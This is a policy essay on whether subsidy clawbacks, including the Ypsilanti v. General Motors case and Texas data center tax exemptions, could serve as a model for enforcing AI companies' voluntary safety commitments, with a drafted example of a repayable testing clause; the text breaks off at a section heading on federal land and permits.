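# Subsidy Clawbacks as a Model for Enforceable AI Safety Commitments

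## What clawbacks are and what AI companies have promised

A subsidy clawback is a contract term that lets a government recover money from a company that accepted public support but fell short of what it promised in return, usually a number of jobs or an amount of investment. American states and cities use clawbacks in deals for new plants and offices, along with related measures that cut or delay support instead of taking it back.

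Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public promises of a different kind, describing how they will test their models, how they will guard them against theft, and when they would hold one back. No law required these pledges when the companies made them, and breaking them carried no penalty. A clawback is one way a government might add a penalty. Little published work connects subsidy clawbacks to AI safety pledges, so most of the lessons for AI from the subsidy record are inferences.

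### A grant for 500 jobs

An incentive agreement is a contract. A government offers tax credits, grants or tax abatements, and in exchange a business creates jobs and invests capital, often over a decade or more, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Owens-Brockway, VWS, and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks*. The performance condition is the stated result on which the benefit depends.

In a hypothetical case, a state promises a manufacturer $10 million for a plant that will employ 500 people by the end of its third year. The state pays $5 million at signing and owes the other $5 million after the third year. At the end of that year, the plant employs 300 people, 60 percent of the number promised.

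A clawback recovers money the manufacturer has already received. If the contract prorates the repayment, a 40 percent shortfall means returning 40 percent of the first payment, or $2 million. *Key Reforms*, a guide from Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns for stricter subsidy rules, notes that many clawback laws similarly scale the penalty to the shortfall. A company that shuts down or leaves the state may have to repay the full subsidy with interest.

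The state could instead use recalibration, leaving the first payment alone and reducing the second from $5 million to $3 million to fit the smaller plant. Under rescission, the state cancels the second payment entirely, and the manufacturer keeps the first $5 million unless the contract also contains a clawback. Governments can combine these terms. A prorated clawback together with a recalibration would leave the manufacturer with $6 million, or 60 percent of the original sum.

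Under pay-for-performance, the state pays nothing until the plant employs 500 people. If it employs only 300, the state has no money to recover. The manufacturer has to finance the plant without help until it reaches the target, which is one reason a company might prefer early payment with a clawback. If the two sides disagree, a state with a clawback has to recover its $2 million from a company that may refuse or be insolvent, while a state that has not yet paid can withhold the money.

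Ledebur and Woodward (1990), in *Adding a Stick to the Carrot*, distinguished clawbacks from penalties, "recisions" and recalibrations, and called clawbacks a largely neglected part of the bargaining between governments and businesses. They observed that European regional policymakers already used a carrot-and-stick approach. American practice has since caught up, at least on paper. In January 2012 Good Jobs First published a review of 238 major subsidy programs in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. It found that 178 had a penalty provision of some kind and 41 paid only on performance, which left 19 with little or no recourse against a company that failed to deliver. Some legislatures require recovery terms by law. A Tennessee statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's economic development department to sign a separate agreement alongside certain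 capital grants. The agreement must reserve the department's right to recover all or part of the money if the recipient does not fulfill its commitments.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced the first joint safety pledges, a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nine more companies joined over the following year, including Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists all sixteen.

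There were eight promises, and the full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies would:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming;
- work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy;
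- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
- prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are specific enough that a breach would be clear, such as the promise to publish a report with a major new model. It is much harder to tell when a company has failed to "prioritize" research. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. The companies intended all the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

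The text sets no penalty for breach and assigns no one to check compliance. The Associated Press noted the same day, in a story PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), raised the possibility of indirect enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public pledge as deception of consumers.

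The weakness showed as the presidency was changing hands. In late 2024, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would stand by their commitments under Donald Trump. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI's spokesperson talked about working with the new administration and pointed to two tweets by its chief executive. A state's contract with a manufacturer normally stays in force when a new governor is elected, but each AI company could decide for itself whether its promises still applied as the administration that had collected them was leaving.

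### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months after the White House event, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organizations signed at first. They included several large American developers and, this time, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

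The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, goes much further than the White House one. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, to check whether its models had crossed them, and to set out in advance what it would do if they had. "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which would mean giving up a product and possibly a great deal of revenue.

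However, the signatory controls every step leading to that point. It sets the thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether it keeps its commitments. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The text provides no remedy if the signatory breaks its commitments.

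One Seoul promise does resemble a performance condition. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and anyone can check whether a document exists. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. METR is a research organization that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Its companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded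 review of nine companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Those companies clearly missed the deadline, and the Seoul text set no penalty for doing so.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

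Most frameworks require certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain capability. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for biology when it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI then may not deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the "Critical" level, where for instance the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. The dangers that appear most often in the twelve documents are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

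METR sorted the contents of the frameworks into nine common elements. The counts date from December 2025.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on the model's behavior | 12 |
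| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will not release a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building one | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When testing takes place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight of the framework | 12 |
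| Updating | How the company revises the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies kept a way to change their own terms, and four stated no condition under which they would stop developing a model. These counts make the documents look slightly stronger than they are, because a vague clause counts as much as a precise one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks on their quality, concluded that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 percent on that scale, three times the median.

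Companies handle breaches of their safety policies internally. The current Anthropic *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of the more detailed on this point. Staff can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously or not, to the officer in charge of the policy or to another executive. Anthropic then investigates, takes corrective action if the report is sound, and updates its board every quarter. If the breach involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. These are real controls, and more than the White House text contained, but none of them entitles anyone outside the company to collect anything after a breach.

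Several frameworks changed in 2026. Anthropic's current version is 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists no later one. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and describes the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, however, opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

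The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still using the framework two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also maintains the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

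For the other large developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) recorded Google DeepMind's version 3.0 from September 2025, Meta's 1.1 from July and xAI's from August as the frameworks current in November 2025. By July 2026, according to the institute, all three companies, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so newer texts have probably replaced some of the 2025 ones. In the same review, the institute judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

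### What the pledges lack

In the invented case, the manufacturer signs a contract that the state can sue to enforce. The manufacturer gets $10 million in exchange, and the contract provides a remedy if it breaks its promise. A safety pledge usually has none of these features. The developer makes it to the public at large, gets no grant or tax break in return, and risks mainly its reputation by breaking it.

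Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reaches a similar judgment from political theory. Rost considers frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design of six arrangements for governing AI, but also the one actually in operation for the most capable systems. Rost's test of accountability requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that this body can impose consequences. Published frameworks and test reports partly meet the first condition, but the pledges create no outside body with the power to impose consequences.

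A clawback creates those consequences only when five parts all work. The company must make a promise definite enough to break, such as 500 jobs by a set date, in return for a benefit that it wants and the government controls. Someone must measure the result, ideally from payroll records that the company cannot alter. The contract must set a repayment, here $2 million. Finally, an official must decide to enforce the contract and bill a local employer who would rather renegotiate. Frontier developers have so far made promises, many of them vague. Much of the measurement also exists, but the developers do most of it themselves. A government that wanted to use the subsidy model would have to tighten both the promises and the measurement, and add the benefit, the repayment terms and the enforcement.

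## When a company's statement becomes a binding promise

Ypsilanti Township in Michigan repeatedly cut General Motors' taxes, expecting the company to keep thousands of people at work there, but never signed an incentive agreement with a performance condition. When GM decided to move one plant's work to Texas, the township had to argue in court that remarks by GM's managers were a promise. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled in *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993) that they were not. Frontier developers' safety pledges are also public statements with no contract behind them, so the case gives some idea of how courts would treat them.

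### The tax abatements at Willow Run

GM had two plants in the township. Hydra-Matic employed about 9,000 people, and Willow Run, which assembled cars, employed more than 4,000. Under a 1974 state law, Michigan towns could cut property taxes for companies that invested in local plants. An applicant had to certify that its project was reasonably likely to create or keep jobs, but the law did not require repayment if the jobs disappeared. The township granted GM eleven of these tax abatements, three of them for Willow Run.

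The lawsuit concerned two tax abatements. In July 1984 the township halved GM's taxes for twelve years on a $175 million investment in equipment to build a new car. *Tax Abatements and Promissory Estoppel* (Lett, 1995), a law review note on the case, reports that GM's application forecast 200 new jobs and 4,300 retained ones. The car sold poorly. In April 1988 GM announced that Willow Run would build the new Chevrolet Caprice instead. Six months later it applied for another twelve-year, 50 percent abatement, on a $75 million project that it forecast would retain 4,900 jobs.

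At the public hearing on GM's tax abatement application, plant manager Harvey Williams read the township board a prepared statement saying that, given "favorable market demand," the project would allow Willow Run to "continue production and maintain continuous employment for our employees." The plant's comptroller then warned that GM would lose 10,000 jobs for every percentage point of market share it lost. Several people in the audience complained that GM had committed itself to nothing. The board unanimously approved the abatement.

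On December 18, 1991, GM announced that it would consolidate Willow Run's work at its plant in Arlington, Texas. The company had projected sales of 330,000 Caprices a year, but it said sales had fallen below 100,000 by late 1991. The township sued in April 1992.

### Why the trial judge found a promise

Judge Shelton, who tried the case, first rejected the argument that the abatement law itself had created a contract. The law did not use the word and provided no contract remedies. He then turned to promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which a court can enforce a promise without a contract because someone reasonably relied on it. The township had to show that:

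- GM made a promise that it should have expected the township to act on;
- the township did act on it, or held back from something because of it;
- only enforcing the promise would avoid an injustice.

Michigan courts add that the promise must be "actual, clear, and definite" and that the reliance must be reasonable.

As Lett recounts, Shelton defined a promise as a statement that the speaker will act in a certain way later, whatever the speaker may want by then. He thought Williams had made such a promise. GM had publicly decided on the $75 million investment before it applied for the abatement, so the township did not need to give up taxes to get the investment. In his view, the only logical reason to give them up was GM's assurance that it would build the cars at Willow Run for as long as it built them at all. The township had lost more than $2 million in local taxes between 1988 and 1992,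 which was enough to show reliance.

GM argued that "favorable market demand" meant enough demand to run both Willow Run and Arlington on two shifts a day. Shelton rejected this reading. Nobody from GM had mentioned Arlington to the township in 1988, and the company offered it nearly five years later, during a lawsuit about Arlington. People were still buying the cars, and GM had agreed at trial that economic necessity was not its justification for closing Willow Run. On February 9, 1993, Shelton barred GM from moving the work. He wrote that it would be a gross inequity to let the company leave after "having lulled the people of the Ypsilanti area" into giving up their taxes.

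### Why the appeal court reversed him

The appeal judges applied the same doctrine and found no promise. They reasoned that assurances of jobs could not count as evidence of one, because abatement laws exist to attract companies that bring jobs, and this law required every applicant to forecast employment. They also expected a company to exaggerate when it wanted something, which lawyers call puffery. They cited an earlier case in which an employer's statement "We look forward to growing together" had not bound it to anything. Williams had expressed only a hope about Willow Run, and had made it conditional on the market.

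The judges added that even if GM had made a promise, relying on it would have been unreasonable. Dillard Craiger, who chaired the county board, had warned the township at two meetings that GM was not committing to stay. At the hearing, a man with eighteen years' service said he would like GM to stay another twelve so that he could retire, "but they are not promising anything." Wesley Prater, the township supervisor, who was chairing the hearing, corrected him about which tax was under discussion but did not dispute his remark about promises. Nobody on the board asked GM to respond, and the resolution granting the abatement did not require GM to keep the plant open.

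The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and GM closed Willow Run's assembly line.

Lett argues that the appeal court was wrong, partly because of a case the state's Supreme Court had decided months earlier. In *State Bank of Standish v. Curry*, a bank that had lent to a farming couple year after year told them it would support them if they stayed in dairy farming. The Supreme Court looked at the whole relationship, including the vague assurance, and reinstated a jury's verdict that the bank had made a promise. GM and the township also had a long relationship, and in 1981 a GM plant manager wrote to the board that "it is not our intention to transfer production operations" away from Ypsilanti. Lett also objects that appeal judges should leave a trial judge's findings alone if the evidence can plausibly support them. Legal opinion was divided, however, and Lett cites a 1993 article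 by Halle Fine Perrion arguing that Shelton, not the appeal court, had erred.

Lett makes a good case that the appeal judges owed Shelton more deference, but the 1981 letter is weaker evidence than it looks. GM wrote it because Wesley Prater, a township trustee, had complained that the company was not committed to keeping up employment. He received a statement of GM's intentions. Seven years later he chaired the hearing on the Caprice abatement, and the township still did not ask for a written commitment. After that, it is hard to say that the township reasonably mistook an intention for a promise.

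### From lawsuits to written terms

Ypsilanti was one of several governments that went to court. Good Jobs First founder Greg LeRoy describes many such suits from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s in his contribution to *Money Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, by Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues (2012). Chicago sued over Playskool, Yonkers over Otis Elevator and Duluth over Diamond Tool, among others. According to LeRoy, states and cities adopted clawbacks after these disputes and later recovered money through clear contracts instead of litigation. He cites the $13 million that Philips Semiconductor repaid Albuquerque in 2002 and the $24.7 million that New York City recovered from Pfizer in 2010.

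LeRoy campaigned for clawbacks throughout this period, and his account probably gives the lawsuits too much credit. Ledebur and Woodward recommended clawbacks to Americans in 1990, before GM announced the move. The lawsuits did show officials what happened without clawbacks.

*The Ideal Deal* (Weber and Santacroce 2007), a handbook for local officials that Good Jobs First co-published, describes other cases with the same omission. Duluth issued $10 million in bonds to help a company buy and modernize the Diamond Tool plant. The two sides discussed guaranteed employment levels but left them out of the final agreement, and the court would not enforce them. West Virginia lent more than $64 million to help Anchor Hocking keep a plant open, but the loan documents did not state that purpose, and the court held that the company had met its obligations by paying off the loan. Roanoke, Virginia, by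 contrast, signed a contract with First Union National Bank stating how many jobs the bank would create and keep, for how long, and what it would pay for each job it failed to create. When the bank cut jobs instead, it refunded what it owed.

Weber and Santacroce advise officials to put the whole agreement in the written contract, because courts often exclude evidence of what the parties said before they signed. If Ypsilanti had signed a contract that didn't mention jobs, a judge might never have considered Williams's speech. The table compares some of the terms they recommend with what was missing at Willow Run.

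| Term | Example in *The Ideal Deal* | The position at Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Indianapolis: at least 95 new full-time jobs averaging $12.65 an hour, and 119 retained at $13.54 | "Continuous employment," with no number |
| Period | Connecticut: no relocation for ten years or until the company repays the loan, whichever is longer | No end date |
| Excuse | Ohio: "market conditions," judged by measures such as two straight quarters of falling manufacturing employment | "Favorable market demand," undefined |
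| Time to correct | Mentor, Ohio: 60 days from written notice | None |
| Repayment | Mentor: up to the full amount of tax the company had avoided | None |
| Proof | Washington County, Oregon: Intel must document its own compliance | The township had to prove a promise existed |
| Waiver | Model wording: a delay in enforcing the contract does not give up the right to enforce it | None |

Repayment terms have another advantage over a suit like Ypsilanti's. Courts are very reluctant to issue orders like Shelton's, which required a company to keep a factory running, and are much more comfortable awarding money.

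The handbook also warns against two phrases that look like commitments. In some loan contracts, the company declares that it "intends to operate" for the length of the loan. A company that closes early has not broken this term if it intended to stay when it signed. A promise to make a "good faith effort" to hire local people is similarly weak, because the employer can nearly always explain why no applicant was suitable.

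### The wording of safety pledges

No township has given up taxes in return for an AI safety pledge, and courts outside Michigan may apply promissory estoppel differently. What follows is therefore an inference from the case. It does not cover consumer protection law on deceptive statements or the newer statutes that bind developers to their frameworks.

The Seoul commitments, in the copy held by AGORA, contain both kinds of language. The promise to publish a framework by a set date is definite enough for a court to judge, and the promise to hold back a model that stays above the risk thresholds uses the verb "commit," which is stronger than anything Williams told the board. The surrounding language is much looser. The companies will set out the processes they "intend to follow" if a model crosses a threshold, which is close to the phrase that Weber and Santacroce warn against. "As appropriate"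 appears four times, leaving open whether companies assess risks before and during training, whether they consider outside evaluations, whether governments help to set the thresholds, and whether governments receive the details that companies keep from the public.

A company in court would also point to the word "voluntary" and to its right to revise its approach, much as GM's side pointed to the warnings at the hearing. The company's argument would be stronger than GM's because its warning is part of the pledge itself.

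It is also unclear who could sue. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but the companies do not promise them anything by name. This does not rule out a claim, because the legal rule quoted in the Ypsilanti opinion also protects a "third person" who relied on a promise. That person would still have to show what they did because of the promise. Ypsilanti could point to $2 million in lost taxes. A government might argue that it held off from regulating because of the companies' promises, but it would have trouble proving this, and more trouble proving that relying on them was reasonable.

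Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test case because its wording has changed so much. Judge Shelton would probably have recognized a promise in the "public commitment" that opened the May 2025 version. The July 2026 version reads more like GM's presentation. In it, Anthropic makes ambitious recommendations for the whole industry but states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It expects to continuously meet the industry-wide standard for protection against the misuse of models to make known biological or chemical weapons, but it "cannot make guarantees." The Michigan appeal judges ruled that expectations of this kind are not enforceable promises.

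The same document still contains some firmer language. Anthropic states that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against that misuse, which include automatic filters on what the model will answer and rewards for people who find ways around them. The company can change the details but undertakes to keep the measures at least as robust. That is a usable baseline, although someone would have to decide whether a new filter was as robust as the old one.

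When Anthropic replaced the 2025 wording in February 2026, people close to the subject disagreed about whether anyone could reasonably have relied on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day the new version came out, argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. The essay conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. In the essay's discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that Anthropic had plainly presented the policy as unconditional and could have written the condition into the commitment if it had meant one.

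The commenter has a point about how the opening read, but a court following the Ypsilanti appeal would probably still side with the company because of the warning and the policy's history. Anthropic's change log lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The company had already revised the policy three times by May 2025, so anyone relying on it knew that it could change. A court that looked at the whole relationship, as the Michigan Supreme Court did in *Curry*, might also consider how the company had described the policy to governments and customers, which could help the company's opponent.

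### Rewriting a testing pledge as a contract term

The Seoul signatories promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training." A company that ran no tests during training could say it had not considered them appropriate. To turn the phrase into a performance condition, the drafter has to decide what the company will do, when, and for whom, and what happens if it fails to do so.

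*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists facts that developers could disclose before a large training run, including its expected start and end dates, the computing power it will use, and which outside groups will test the model and for how many weeks. Belfield argues that developers already hold this information, so reporting it should cost little compared with the training itself. Companies could give the commercially sensitive parts to governments alone. Belfield proposes disclosure rather than contracts, but a contract can use the same facts to define what a developer must do.

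Suppose a government agency has given a developer a $10 million grant toward a computing cluster. The grant agreement could include this invented clause:

> The Developer shall test each Covered Model for the capabilities listed in Schedule A when training has used 25, 50 and 75 percent of the planned computing power. At least 30 days before training begins, the Developer shall give the Agency the planned dates, the planned computing power and the name of the outside tester. The Developer shall deliver the tester's full results to the Agency within 14 days of each test. If the Developer misses a test or a delivery and does not correct the failure within 30 days of written notice, it shall repay the Agency $1 million of the Grant for each test affected.

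The agreement would define a Covered Model by the computing power used to train it, and Schedule A would contain the test questions and scoring rules. A developer that skipped all three tests of one model would owe $3 million, but it could avoid paying by later testing copies of the model saved at each stage. In a dispute, the judge would not have to decide whether the developer had made a promise or to whom.

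The repayment clause needs careful drafting because, as Weber and Santacroce explain, courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance only if the loss is hard to measure, the sum is a reasonable estimate of it, and the parties did not design it to deter or punish. In a safety agreement, however, deterrence would be the clause's main purpose. The payment is easier to defend if it is described as the return of part of a grant rather than as a fine, and a statute authorizing the penalty may override the ordinary contract rule. A statute could also let outsiders enforce the clause if the agency lost interest, since they often have no right to enforce a contract they did not sign. The handbook reproduces a model law that lets taxpayers sue when a government fails to recover a subsidy.

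The developer loses the freedom to decide when testing is useful. A model's abilities can change unexpectedly during training, as Belfield points out, and if they jumped just after the halfway test, this clause wouldn't require another test until the next scheduled one. A conscientious developer could test at once under either the original pledge or the contract, but under the contract it would also have to pay for the scheduled tests. A less conscientious developer would have an excuse to run only the scheduled tests.

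Schedule A would cause more trouble than the dates, because a test of dangerous capabilities can become too easy or irrelevant within a few model releases. A full-time job, by contrast, means much the same at the end of a five-year agreement as at the beginning. Anthropic gives this as a reason why it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. This explanation suits the company, but it is also a fair description of the science. A contract that required the best tests of 2024 would now have developers running obsolete ones.

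The agreement could restore some of this flexibility by letting the agency and the developer update Schedule A together every six months. The old tests would stay in force until both had signed the new list. The agreement could also excuse a missed test for reasons defined in advance, as Ohio does with its employment statistics. Each of these provisions gives the developer something to bargain over later, and many subsidy agreements are amended this way. But the developer would need the agency's signature to change its duty, whereas under the Seoul text it needs only to publish its reasons.

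## What a government can withhold or take back

The invented testing clause works only if a developer will accept conditions in return for a $10 million grant. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $10 million every 80 minutes. A developer of that size would hardly need the grant and might refuse it to avoid the conditions. To get safety commitments from such a company, a government has to offer something much larger, or something the company can't easily buy.

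American governments already give AI companies and their data center partners tax exemptions, land and help with permits. The state tax exemptions alone cost billions of dollars a year. The conditions on these benefits mostly concern investment and jobs, although for six months in 2025 a federal order also tied the use of public land to the testing and security of AI models.

### Recovering different kinds of benefit

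A company may already have spent a cash grant when the government asks for it back. A property tax abatement is easier to control because the company saves some money each year, so the government can cancel the remaining years even if it never recovers the earlier savings. A loan gives the government a lender's rights, but only while the company owes it money. Weber (2007) points out in *Negotiating the Ideal Deal* that Anchor Hocking's contract let the company repay West Virginia early without penalty, and so end the state's hold over its plant.

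The table applies the same reasoning to the benefits that data centers receive or seek. The entries are inferences from how each benefit works, and a carefully written contract could improve on some of them.

| Benefit | What the government can withhold after a breach | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Unpaid installments | The money, if the company still has it |
| Property tax abatement | The remaining years | Tax the company avoided earlier |
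| Sales tax exemption | The exemption on future purchases | Tax the company avoided on past purchases |
| Loan | Further advances | The balance, if the contract treats the breach as a default |
| Lease of public land | Renewal or expansion | The site, if the lease allows it |
| Roads and power lines | Later phases | At most their cost |
| Faster permits | Speed on the next project | Nothing, since the company has already saved the time |
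| Government contract | Future orders | Usually nothing for work already delivered |

Weber prefers pay-for-performance, which avoids the problem of recovering money already paid. Bismarck, North Dakota, agreed on a $2.5 million package that paid Coventry Healthcare a larger amount for each successive group of employees it hired. Chicago makes some developers pay for their own projects first and reimburses them from the additional property tax the projects generate.

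Pay-for-performance suits a safety pledge less well than a jobs pledge. A city can count employees and then pay, but a developer has to keep its model weights secure for as long as they are worth stealing. The government would have to spread its payments over that whole period or stop paying while the duty continued.

Another remedy Weber lists is barring a company that breaks its agreement from future incentives. This could matter more to AI companies than to most manufacturers. A manufacturer may build one plant in a state and never need the state's help again, while a company that keeps adding data centers and replacing their chips has a continuing reason to stay eligible.

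### Which governments can bargain

Companies usually start with an advantage over local governments because they can move elsewhere. A company also knows how much help its project needs and whether it is seriously considering another site, while the town has to guess. According to Weber, some governments still get good terms because leverage belongs to whichever side would lose less if the deal collapsed.

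Some cities can set terms for companies because they have something companies badly want. Chicago could make developers wait for their money because retailers wanted to be there. San Francisco and Los Angeles owned valuable building sites and used them to obtain cultural facilities and public spaces. Berkeley and Cambridge, whose educated workforces attract companies, put job quality standards in their incentive contracts.

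Wealth doesn't explain everything, though. New York City signed several deals with "employment cushions" that let companies lay off workers without breaking their contracts, while Detroit, St. Louis and Rochester attached job standards to at least one subsidy each. Weber suggests that local activists pressured officials in some poorer cities. She also thinks large cities benefit from negotiating often and being able to pay for skilled staff. Indianapolis, under a Republican mayor who insisted on wage standards, canceled five companies' tax abatements in 1996 because they had not created the jobs they promised.

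These are mostly individual cases, and Weber acknowledges it is hard to say which factors predict a good deal or whether better contracts produce better results. She offers some evidence against the common fear that clawbacks drive companies away. A Toyota vice president told a trade magazine that states with such terms were not "crossed off" the company's list. He complained about governments that introduced clawbacks at the last minute, and advised them to raise the subject at the start.

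Weber's chapter concerns incentives that officials negotiate one at a time. State tax breaks for data centers mostly go to any company that meets thresholds set by law. For those tax breaks, the legislature would have to write a safety condition into the law.

### State tax breaks for data centers

At least 36 states exempt data centers from sales tax on equipment such as chips, cables and generators, according to Good Jobs First's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals* (November 2025). Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (December 2026) put the number at 38 to 40. Fortune (2026) reported that to qualify for the exemption, Illinois requires an investment of at least $250 million, while Virginia requires $150 million and, at each site, at least 50 new jobs that pay more than 150 percent of the local average wage.

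Texas already has a clawback on data centers. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), the owner of a data center larger than 100,000 square feet agrees to invest $200 million and create at least 20 jobs that pay 120 percent of the area's median salary. In exchange, the data center is exempt from the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, electricity and many other purchases for up to 15 years. Larger projects can qualify for 20 years. The exemption starts immediately, but the company has five years to meet the conditions and has to repay the tax if it fails.

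By July 2026, Texas had certified 138 data centers and audited 20. Six of those 20 had broken the terms, at least four of them by creating too few jobs. One company gave up its certification, and the state ordered it to repay nearly $5.6 million (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*). So states do demand money back from data center companies, at least when the promise is as simple as employing 20 people.

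The exemption cost the state $5.4 million in 2015. In 2025, the state forecast a loss of $3.2 billion over two years, a figure officials now consider almost certainly too low. For comparison, Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025) reported that the ten states with the largest losses together waived about $3.1 billion in the most recent year with data.

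One reason for the growth is that the exemption covers everything a qualifying company buys. Gainey reports that nine Texas projects had to invest a combined $2.7 billion and invested more than $9.1 billion. At the Texas rate, a company that buys $10 billion of servers avoids $625 million in tax. A sales tax exemption is a more promising basis for a clawback than a fixed grant because the amount at stake rises with the company's spending. The company also has to replace its servers every few years, so a state could refuse to exempt the next purchase instead of pursuing tax from the last one.

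The public often can't find out who benefits. Only 11 of the 36 states name the companies that receive the exemptions, and fewer disclose how much each one saves. No state publishes both expected and actual job numbers, according to Good Jobs First (2025). Route Fifty's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025) described projects that operate under nondisclosure agreements, code names and subsidiaries' names. Virginia, the world's largest data center market, gives up nearly $1 billion a year without naming the recipients, according to Stateline (2025). The figures also leave out local property tax abatements, corporate income tax credits and discounts on electricity and water, so total public support is larger.

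This secrecy would seriously weaken a safety clawback. If a developer broke a safety condition in Virginia, most people would have no way to know that it had received a tax break, let alone how much the state could demand back. An official who ignored the breach would face little pressure to act.

Several states are now reconsidering their exemptions. The chair of the Texas Senate's finance committee says she will file a bill to reform or repeal the state's tax break. Virginia has approved a tax on data centers' electricity use but kept its exemption (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Washington's governor wants to end his state's last exemption for new data centers and forbid public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about them.

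By Weber's reasoning, these states should have more leverage than before, because they would lose less if a company went elsewhere. A legislature considering repeal could offer to keep the exemption for companies that accept safety conditions. If it repeals the exemption outright, it saves the money but can no longer offer the exemption in exchange for those conditions. It would be harder to impose conditions on companies that already hold a 15- or 20-year exemption, although Fortune describes some exemptions that come up for renewal every five years, when a state could add new terms.

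### Federal land and faster permits

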